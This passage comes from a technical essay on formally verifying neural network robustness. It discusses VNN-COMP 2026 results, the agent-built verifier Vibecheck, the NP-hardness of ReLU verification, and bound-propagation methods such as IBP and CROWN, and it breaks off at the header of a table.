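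The number of pixels that may change matters so much because it limits how many ReLUs can be unstable. Each filter in the first layer covers a 3 × 3 patch, so changing one pixel affects at most nine positions per filter. With 64 filters, that makes 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The others receive the same input as before, so they are stable. The affected patch grows to at most 5 × 5 positions in the second layer and 13 × 13 (out of 14 × 14) in the last convolutional layer, but the early layers hold most of the neurons. In total, one pixel can affect at most about 420,000 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs, or 3%, and many of those will be stable anyway. If every pixel may change, all 13.6 million can be affected.

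The radius matters just as much, but the benchmark's description does not state it. All 18 properties turned out to be true, and no tool found a counterexample, although the same tools find them readily elsewhere. Bak describes VGG-16 only as a well-studied architecture and mentions no training against attacks. If the network had no such training, the fact that all 18 properties were true suggests that the permitted changes are small.

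The proofs show that current software can load a network of this size, compute sound bounds through all its layers and finish, so verifiers can run on ImageNet networks. This is still far from certifying an ImageNet model, which would require one stated radius, applied to every pixel, and a recorded proof or failure for each image in a test set. At 1,100 seconds per image, the usual ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take about 640 days on one machine, or a little over six days on a hundred. Many companies could pay for that, but they could not count on most runs ending in a proof at a useful radius. The 18 examples, sized by hand, cannot be used to estimate what share would.

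### Small transformers, large lattices

The transformer benchmark has 200 instances, 100 for each of its two networks, and lets every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 1/255, a single colour step. The α,β-CROWN team excluded images that a CROWN-like method proves easily and those for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN proved 123 instances within the 100-second limit, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

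ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, officially beat them all with 200 out of 200. There are good reasons not to believe this score. The report lists running times for the first few dozen instances, and ACT takes about one second on each, whether the other tools need two seconds, need nearly a minute or fail altogether. ACT also solved less than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances, even though their convolutional networks are much more familiar in verification research. And the filter has removed almost every instance that could expose a mistake. If a tool answered "proven" to all 200 instances without doing any work, it would get full marks unless a competitor found a counterexample, which 1,000 restarts of PGD had failed to do. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' warning that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. This doesn't prove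 that ACT is wrong on any particular instance, but no other tool has confirmed up to 77 of its claims, so 61.5% is the safer figure for the state of the art. Leaving ACT out would not change who came first or second in the overall competition.

By contrast, five tools solved all 32 lattice network instances, even though the largest network has 67 million parameters, nearly 900 times as many as the larger transformer. α,β-CROWN took less than 8 seconds on each of the last seven instances, where most tools were slowest. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed these networks to compare general verifiers with algorithms built for this architecture, which computes its output from minima and maxima of linear functions.

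These networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2, so the set to verify is a square. A verifier can cut each side into 100 pieces and bound the output on each of the 10,000 small squares. For a CIFAR-10 image, even cutting each of the 3,072 inputs in half produces 2^3072 pieces, a number with 925 digits. Two inputs are so few that SobolBox, which only runs the network on sample inputs and cannot prove anything, got all 32 right as well. Ferlez also inflated the parameter count by stacking many separate computation paths into one fully connected network.

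The results for image generators are similar. The largest generator is about the same size but has only five inputs, and the two best tools solved 20 of 21 instances.

### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck, which did not exist in 2025, came second in the regular track with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It solved 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means telling an AI system what a program should do and letting it write the code.

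The same group also entered nnenum, a star-set verifier it has developed for years, and it came eleventh with 489.3 points. The gap between the two tools is remarkable, even though they are not quite comparable because nnenum ran without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks.

Most of the techniques were already in the literature. Ladner and colleagues list bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its makers describe as "maybe new". Bak also has much more relevant experience than a typical user of a coding agent. He has written verifiers for years, co-organises the competition and proposed several of its benchmarks, including VGG-16. Many of the benchmarks are public from earlier years, so a developer can test against them repeatedly. Someone without Bak's background might have got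 a much worse program from the same agent and might not have noticed.

Even so, the result weakens the explanation that verification stays small because academic groups lack the programmers to make good methods work on big networks. Agents wrote code over two months that reached 98% of the winner's solved instances. Programming now takes much less human effort, yet the agent-written program stopped at the same 139 TinyImageNet proofs as the winner. This suggests that the limit lies in the methods, which the two programs largely share.

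### Ten times larger every year?

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, another of the organisers, has estimated in slides for a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) that the size of networks that can be verified has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2017. If that pace continued, the gap to production models would close in a few years.

The estimate of tenfold annual growth roughly holds from 2017 to 2022, but not through 2026. The ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex handled in 2017 have 300 ReLUs, and VGG-16, which entered the competition in 2022, has 13.6 million. That is a factor of 45,000 in five years, or about 8.5 a year. But VGG-16 was still the competition's largest network in 2026, which lowers the average to 3.3 a year over nine years. Tenfold annual growth would have led to 300 billion ReLUs by then.

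The starting point is just as uncertain. In the 2019 version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. Measured from that network, growth up to 2026 is a factor of about 127, or about a doubling each year. The comparison also favors the later result, because a few of VGG-16's instances vary only one pixel, while Tjeng and colleagues let the whole image vary. Tenfold growth fairly describes the years in which people first tried large networks, but it has already proved wrong as a forecast.

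Speed on a fixed problem has improved much more convincingly. Katz and colleagues spent about four and a half days on one ACAS Xu property and left four of its 45 networks undecided. The first 45 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 results were all proved, and if the list follows the numbering of the properties, they are the same property on the same networks. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each, and well under two minutes in total. Newer hardware explains some of this several-thousandfold speedup, but hardly all of it. Three tools solved all 186 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark.

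Progress between 2022 and 2026 is harder to judge from the competition results, even where a benchmark has kept its name. A score of 100 only means that no tool did better that year, so scores from different years cannot be compared. The same name can also stand for different instances, because many proposers draw their images at random and, in 2025, teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks on counterexamples. The rest has been fairly stable. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reviews the competitions of 2020 to 2022, and *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard file formats and the choice of rented hardware that the 2026 edition still uses. Kaulen and colleagues' account of 2025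 describes the same machines and points, except that 2025 was the first year without a bonus for speed.

The competing tools have changed more than the rules. The VNN-COMP website for 2022 lists MN-BaB in second place and VeriNet in third, and neither took part in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both of those years. PyRAT came third both times, after moving from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, and NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although it solved most of the instances. Among other ideas for the future, Ladner and colleagues suggest benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Until these exist, supporting a claim that verification has improved by a given factor since 2022 requires rerunning the old tools on the old instances.

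### Habit or difficulty

The 2026 results give some reason to think that habit keeps the benchmarks small. In 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, not counting ACT's transformer score, and in all six extended ones, at least one tool solved every instance. α,β-CROWN alone solved 94% of the regular instances. Scores that stay this high call for harder benchmarks, but the largest network and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks date from 2022, and the transformers from 2023. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 99.3% of a malware benchmark on which the winner solved 100%.

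One good reason for this is comparability. A new method's results mean little unless it is tested on the same problems as earlier methods, which is also why papers such as Zhang and colleagues' still use MNIST and CIFAR-10. A less comfortable reason is that the people who build the tools also build the tests. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 2026 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers. To its credit, the team made them hard for its own basic method, but a team naturally proposes problems on which its tool can show good results.

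The competition's rules explain the small benchmarks less well than they first seem to. They don't limit network size, and Bak entered a network with 138 million parameters without special permission. A proposer can also get an hour per instance by submitting only six instances.

Results on larger or less familiar networks count against habit as the reason benchmarks stay small. Of the nine tools that listed VGG-16 among their benchmarks or entered every benchmark in its track, five, including NNV, nnenum and SuperSimple, recorded no solved instances, not even among the 15 that α,β-CROWN finished in seconds. The transformers, proposed to move beyond familiar networks, were tiny and used a simpler substitute for one of the usual normalisation steps, but more than a third of their instances remained unsolved. On a new benchmark of networks trained to be provable, which Kaulen filled largely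 with instances that take α,β-CROWN a long time, the winner solved 63.3%. Proposers who want difficult benchmarks can therefore make them with images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

Memory is one of the practical limits. CROWN expresses each neuron's bounds as a linear function of the image, with one coefficient for every input that can influence the neuron. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a neuron can depend on a patch of up to 196 × 196 pixels, or 115,248 input values, and the layer has 100,352 neurons. At four bytes per coefficient, a table of the layer's coefficients takes about 46 GB, nearly twice the memory of the competition's largest GPU. A verifier can compute the table in portions, or only for the neurons that need it, and α,β-CROWN evidently completes the computation. This is feasible once per image, but branch and bound may need updated bounds for thousands of cases.

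Habit and difficulty therefore seem to explain different parts of the gap. Verifiers can handle large convolutional networks when only a small part of the input can change, but few people have tried this with anything except VGG-16, so such results are scarce mostly out of habit. When every pixel can change by a useful amount, the best tools already leave a fifth of the filtered CIFAR-100 instances unsolved, and a bigger benchmark would mainly produce more timeouts. It is not known exactly how large a network the tools could handle under those conditions. The 2026 competition has few image classifiers between the ResNets with 3.8 million parameters and VGG-16 with 138 million. MetaRoom's networks have up to 7.4 million, but their camera barely moves. The basic network in the certified-training benchmark has about 17 million, but its images are at most 64 × 64 pixels and it is trained to make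 proofs easier. Somebody could build a benchmark of standard networks in that range, with one fixed radius and every pixel free to change, and run it on the organisers' public platform.

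## Why exact proofs can take exponential time

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, so better software would not remove it. In an appendix to the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method in over fifty years, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this has not been proved.

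The NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to check that none exists, and in the worst case even the shortest proof may be exponentially long. VNN-COMP likewise requires evidence only for the answer "violated". Ladner and colleagues mention checkable proofs only as a longer-term goal.

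### From a logic puzzle to a network

The argument translates 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that are each true or false. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of those literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

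Take the single clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and first counts the true literals:

s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃

A ReLU then turns the count into a verdict on the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

If no literal is true, s is 0, the ReLU outputs 1, and y is 0. If one literal is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If two or three are true, 1 − s is negative, so the ReLU still outputs 0 and y is still 1. Of the eight possible assignments, only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 gives y = 0. The network computes y for each of the m clauses and adds the results, so its output equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

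However, network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, every literal is worth 1/2, every clause has s = 1.5, and every clause outputs 1. Even a contradictory formula would then look satisfiable, so the network needs a second part that rules out in-between values. For each input, Katz and colleagues add the expression

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

where ε is a very small number (unrelated to the perturbation radius), and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 meet this requirement. In fact every x between 0 and 1 does, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out. At x = 1/2, both terms are simply zero. The original construction therefore lets the all-halves input through and would count every formula as satisfiable.

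Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty part with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2. This equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be zero for each input x therefore restricts every input to 0 or 1, which makes the translation correct.

Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues propose to guess an input and run the network on it. This is quick only if the input can be written with reasonably few digits, and they give no reason why it can. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input or rules one out in polynomial time. This argument supplies the missing limit on the number of digits. It also shows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number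 of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

The theorem therefore holds, although its first published proof is wrong. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned the construction into a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU. It has 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, one for each clause and two for each variable. For the formula to hold, one output must be at least 1. The other must be at most 0, which rules out inputs between true and false. No network in the benchmark needs more than 700 ReLUs, yet 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments. Manino mainly wanted to find bugs. He knows the correct answer to every instance in advance, which is rarely true of networks trained on images.

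### Simple networks can be hard too

Sälzer and Lange went on to look for restrictions that would make the problem easy, and mostly found that it stays hard. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough. Their network computes, for n variables,

Σ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σ ReLU(1 − number of true literals in the clause)

with the first sum over variables and the second over clauses. Each variable contributes at most 1/2, and only when it is exactly 0 or 1. Each unsatisfied clause subtracts something. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Anyone who could always find the maximum of such a small network over a box could solve 3-SAT, and a local robustness proof under ℓ∞ is also a statement about a maximum over a box, namely the largest lead of a wrong class over the right one.

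The problem also remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Restricting weights to a few values, as engineers do to make networks smaller and faster, therefore does not avoid this hardness in general.

Exact verification is easier for networks with few inputs, but even a few more inputs can make it impractical. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so checking the regions one by one is a complete verification method. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, there are at most about n^(hd) regions. For one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, that is up to about a million regions with two inputs and 10¹⁵ with five. At a million regions per second, checking them all would take up to about one second with two inputs and 32 years with five.

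*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no exact method can limit the exponential part of its running time to a factor that depends only on the number of inputs d, as in 2^d × n³. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. The paper also shows that going through all the regions is close to the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables.

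Depth can make even a network with one input hard. Consider a layer that computes

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Two ReLUs can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy gives four pieces, a third copy gives eight, and 50 copies give 2⁵⁰ pieces from 100 ReLUs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with a single input can produce a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers may grow.

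Froese and colleagues show that even approximating a network's maximum output within a fixed factor is NP-hard, however large the factor. If the maximum is either zero or positive, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million still distinguishes the two cases, and telling them apart is already NP-hard. The relaxations used by fast verifiers return a valid upper bound in polynomial time, but with no guarantee of how close it is to the true maximum.

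The same paper covers the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more. If it were easy to compute, it would offer a quicker way to prove robustness, because a network that can stretch distances only slightly cannot change its scores much when the image changes slightly.

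### What the exponent means in practice

If a network has k unstable neurons, a verifier must check all 2ᵏ combinations of their states in the worst case. The table is based on an assumed rate of a million combinations per second.

| Unstable neurons | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
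| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |

Adding ten unstable neurons multiplies the time by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more in the same time.

Actual running times are far shorter than the exponential worst case. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had 546 unstable ReLUs on a typical image, which allows about 10¹⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive states, but the solver took 136 seconds on average. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so it could have up to about 10⁵¹ linear regions, yet current tools prove some of its properties in a second or two.

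Real instances are easier partly because a verifier can discard many cases together. Once the bounds prove the property with only some of the neurons fixed, the verifier doesn't need to check the states of the others. If this always happened within ten splits, the search would end after at most 1,024 cases, whether k was 50 or 5,000. Fixing one neuron can also stabilise others, as with the two identical neurons in the one-input toy network. Many combinations of neuron states correspond to no input at all. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could ignore or discard many ReLUs in their experiments, which shrank the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

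For the certified-training benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network. Even so, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those runs took about 35 days of computing time in total.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
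|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Even a 5% timeout rate can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all the images that timed out are robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy is 74.61%, while the standard network's can be at most 72.62%.

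### What raises the number of unstable neurons

The effect of the radius is easy to calculate in the first layer. If a neuron's input is z₀ for the original image and each pixel can change by up to ε, the input can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. The neuron is unstable if this range crosses zero. For a filter with 27 weights whose absolute values average 0.1, the sum is 2.7. Its neurons are unstable if z₀ is within 0.021 of zero at a radius of 2/255, or within 0.085 at 8/255.

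A larger radius does not always make an instance harder. At a tiny radius, simple bounds prove the property at once, and at a large one an attack soon finds a counterexample. The hardest instances lie in between, where the property is true by a small margin or false only in a few hard-to-find places. Training also affects difficulty. Verification times out less often on Kaulen's networks for 8/255 than on those for 2/255, but he trained each network for its own radius, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the radius.

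Widening a layer adds neurons that may be unstable. If one neuron in 20 is unstable, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 50 unstable neurons and a layer of 2,000 has 100, so doubling the width squares the number of combinations. Kaulen's wide networks had more timeouts at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, which is consistent with this, but widening made no difference at 8/255.

In deeper networks, later layers receive ranges of values, and the verifier's bounds on these ranges are too wide by an amount that tends to grow from layer to layer. The verifier then has to treat some neurons as unstable even though they never switch.

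Ordinary training does nothing to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. It optimizes for correct labels, and a neuron whose input is just above zero serves that purpose as well as one whose input is far above it. Certified training is designed to lower the number. Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks have the same architecture but very different numbers of unstable ReLUs, only because they were trained differently.

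### Making the same function harder to verify

Trained networks differ in more than their unstable neurons, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of those neurons. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter adds unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes, so the accuracy, the correct answer and any counterexamples stay the same.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any numbers z and t,

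z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and just passes z on. With t = 2, the right-hand side computes the same value, but both of its ReLUs switch at z = 2, so both are unstable. If a verifier relaxes them separately with the triangle from the first section, it can no longer tell that the result equals z. At z = 2 it has to allow for anything from 1.5 to 2.5. (Sälzer and Lange use the case t = 0 to replace the linear nodes in their constructions with pairs of ReLUs.)

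The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances. Li and Nguyen started from four older benchmarks: ACAS Xu, fully connected MNIST networks, and two CIFAR-10 sets called Oval21 and Cifar Biasfield. They included both the original and the rewritten networks. The rewritten instances get three times as much time, which gives some idea of the slowdown they expected, but Ladner and colleagues do not report a measured slowdown. Because the time limits differ, comparing how many instances a tool solves in each group would understate the effect of rewriting.

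The rewriting shows that two networks can give identical answers to every image and still differ greatly in how long a proof takes. A long verification time is therefore not evidence that the task itself is complicated.

### Reducing the search

A verifier can shrink a network by deleting neurons that are inactive for every input in the set and multiplying the weights of neurons that are always active into the next layer. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, this would remove more than 99% of the ReLUs for a typical image. The reduction loses no precision, but the smaller network is valid only near that image, so the verifier has to repeat the reduction for each new image.

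Abstraction goes further and accepts some error. For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(2.2x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. Replacing the first neuron with a copy of the second gives 2·ReLU(2.2x − 1), which is never smaller than f and has only one unstable neuron to split. Its maximum is 2.4, which proves f ≤ 2.5. The bound f ≤ 2.3 is also true, since the maximum of f is 2.2, but the verifier has to undo the merger to prove it because the simplified function exceeds 2.3. The star-set verifier nnenum works with several such levels of precision and uses the slower ones only where needed.

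The best-documented gain has come from running many cases in parallel, which makes Beta-CROWN up to a thousand times faster than linear programming. Because the bounds let verifiers skip most of the 2ᵏ cases, this speedup lets them handle many more additional neurons than the ten it would allow if they had to examine every case.

The order of the search also matters, especially when the property is false. Standard branch and bound takes unsettled cases in the order in which they arise. Oliva, the method by Zhang and colleagues, starts with the cases it judges most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how many splits have already been made and how far the computed bound falls below zero. In their small worked example, two unsettled cases have bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva splits the case with the bound of −2 first, finds a counterexample there, and saves two calls to the bounding method.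 On larger networks, it was up to 25 times faster than earlier methods for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10. These are the largest speedups, and the gains are mostly on false properties, because a verifier has to settle every case to prove a true property, regardless of the order.

Cutting planes help prove true properties. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some points that the relaxation wrongly allows. In the toy network f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the triangle relaxation gives a maximum of 0.5 because it allows the first neuron to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. Adding the inequality "first output ≤ second output" lowers the maximum to 0 without any splits. In a real network, it is hard to find such inequalities quickly and to use them on a GPU. α,β-CROWN has two components for this, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

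NeuralSAT is built around clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. Suppose the verifier has fixed 20 neurons and finds that this case cannot contain a counterexample. If the reasoning depended on only two of them, say neuron 3 being on and neuron 17 being off, the verifier stores the rule that this combination can never lead to a counterexample. The rule then applies everywhere in the search. With 50 unstable neurons, it eliminates a quarter of all combinations, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A rule that involves all 20 neurons would eliminate only about one combination in a million, so the benefit depends on finding rules that involve few neurons.

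Compositional verification divides the network instead of the cases. A verifier first proves that the front half always produces values within some set A, then proves the property for the back half, assuming that its input lies in A. If each half has 25 unstable neurons, the verifier has to check at most 2²⁵ + 2²⁵ cases instead of 2⁵⁰. At a million cases per second, that takes about a minute instead of 36 years. But A usually also contains values that the front half never produces, and these can make the proof fail. In the toy network, the front half outputs two equal numbers between 0 and 1. The proof fails if A contains every pair of numbers in that range, because the back half can then seem to reach 1, but it succeeds if A contains only the equal pairs. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, the developers of NeuralSAT, have worked on this approach with two colleagues. They call it assume-guarantee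 reasoning, its usual name in software verification.

The competition compares whole tools, so it is hard to tell how much each technique contributes. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, for example, differ in much more than clause learning. The combined effect of the search techniques is easier to see. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 544. SuperSimple's lack of a GPU explains part of the difference.

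### What worst-case theory cannot show

NP-completeness means that some networks are hard to verify, assuming no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. Networks trained on photographs may not be among them. The proofs use networks whose weights deliberately encode a logic problem, and training is unlikely to produce similar weights. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably in practice, as SAT solvers often do.

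For the same reason, the theorems cannot explain why published proofs cover networks of a particular size. They describe how worst-case running time grows, and would still hold if verifiers could routinely handle networks with a billion neurons.

No theorem shows that exact proofs are easier in practice, either. A local robustness proof under ℓ∞ has to cover all 3,072 dimensions of the box around a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly all the pictures in that box contain noise that no camera would produce. The effective number of inputs is therefore not necessarily small, even if real images lie close to a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, a common assumption that Froese and colleagues mention.

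How fast verification time grows for trained networks is therefore a question for experiments. Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks provide a first hint. The second network has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs as the first, and its proofs took 39 times as long. If time were proportional to 2ᵏ, they would have taken about 10¹²⁸ times as long. The measured increase corresponds to time growing roughly as the 2.4th power of k. Two small networks are far too few to establish a rule, and a deeper network might behave differently, because the verifier can stop exploring a branch early only if its bounds are tight enough to settle that branch.

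## Why fast bounds become loose in large networks

A verifier has to compute bounds for every neuron, and branch and bound repeats this for thousands of cases, so on a large network the method has to be fast. Fast methods discard information about how neurons depend on one another, which loosens the bounds. Loose bounds in one layer widen the bounds in the next, so the error tends to grow with depth.

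### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is plain interval arithmetic applied to whole layers. For each neuron it stores the midpoint m and the radius r of an interval. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns them into

m′ = Wm + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A ReLU then replaces the bounds l and u with max(0, l) and max(0, u). One sweep from the image to the output takes about as much work as running the network twice.

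The formula for r′ lets every input take its worst value at once, separately for each neuron. A network with two inputs and no ReLUs shows how much this can cost. Each of its 20 layers applies the same matrix:

W = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Applying W twice gives back the original numbers, so the 20-layer network computes the identity. But each row of |W| adds up to √2, so IBP multiplies the radius by √2 in every layer, and by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over all 20. If each input can change by 1/255, a single colour step, the true output changes by at most 1/255, but the computed bounds allow a change of about 4, which is four times the range from black to white.

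W rotates the square of possible inputs so that it stands on a corner. IBP can only represent boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so it replaces the tilted square with a larger box that encloses it. The next layer tilts that larger box, which must then be enclosed in turn.

Wider layers make this worse. A filter in the second layer of VGG-16 has 576 weights. If each had an absolute value of 1/24, the radius would grow by a factor of 24, or 12 if the ReLUs then cut every interval in half. Even with the halving, five such layers would multiply the radius by about 250,000. Training can produce weights that enlarge the radius much less, which is why IBP is still useful for networks trained with it.

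### Linear bounds

CROWN avoids the loss in the 20-layer example by working backwards with formulas. To bound the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, it first writes that lead as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each unstable ReLU with one of two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with α between 0 and 1

For a lower bound on the sum, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets the lower line and one with a negative coefficient gets the upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs. Multiplying its coefficients by the layer's weight matrix expresses it in terms of the layer before. Once the verifier reaches the image x, it has a bound of the form a·x + d, whose minimum over a box of radius ε around the image x₀ is

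a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Absolute values appear only here, after all the matrices have been multiplied. In the 20-layer network, the product is the identity, so the vector a has a single 1 and the bound is exact.

The lines require the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. The verifier computes these by running the same procedure from each layer back to the image. Salman, Yang and colleagues note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that the total work therefore grows with the square of the depth. VGG-16 has 16 weighted layers, so it needs 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 layer steps, compared with 16 for IBP.

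Several methods differ only in how they set α. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly set α for each neuron to keep the error small. The area between the ReLU and the line y = 0 is u²/2, and the area between the ReLU and the line y = z is l²/2, so y = z is the better of the two lines if u is larger than −l, and y = 0 is better otherwise.

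Choosing the relaxation with the smallest area at one neuron does not necessarily give the best bound at the output. α-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes to improve the output bound. According to its developers, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, it tunes the bounds of the hidden layers and the output jointly. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time and the result is still sound.

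But no slope can repair the upper line. Put a ReLU after the first layer of the example network, let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and take the first output of the second layer:

g = [ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)] / √2

The true maximum of g is 1. Both ReLU inputs range from −√2 to √2, so IBP bounds each ReLU by √2 and gives g ≤ 2. With the upper lines, x₂ cancels because the two neurons depend on it in opposite ways. This leaves g ≤ 1 + x₁/2, which is at most 1.5. The remaining error comes entirely from the two unstable neurons.

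At each unstable neuron, the upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For bounds of −1 and 1, the gap is 0.5. If loose bounds from earlier layers widen these to −1.5 and 1.5, the gap grows to 0.75. Loose bounds can also create gaps at neurons that never switch. A neuron whose input always lies between 0.2 and 2.2 has no gap, but if its computed bounds are −0.3 and 2.7, the verifier treats it as unstable, with a gap of 0.27.

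This arithmetic also explains why bounds are much tighter at tiny radii. In the first layer, a larger ε makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap at each. If the neurons' inputs are spread evenly around zero, the number of unstable neurons and the gap at each both grow roughly in proportion to ε. The total error then grows roughly with ε², so going from 2/255 to 8/255 increases it about 16-fold. In later layers the error can grow faster, because the computed input ranges also become too wide.

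### The best single-neuron relaxation

After researchers published a series of fast relaxations around 2018, Salman and colleagues tested how far better ones could close the gap to exact verification. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of z, so they computed the best bounds that triangles allow, using an exact linear programming solver instead of fast formulas.

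LP-ALL solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments used only small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, but took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For VGG-16, the hidden neurons alone would require about 27 million linear programs per image.

The table shows three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network mislabels, either unchanged or after some permitted change. The true robust error lies between the values in the third and fourth columns. LP-GREEDY is an earlier fast method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter.

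| Training | Radius | Errors found | Limit from mixed-integer solver | Limit from LP-ALL | Limit from LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
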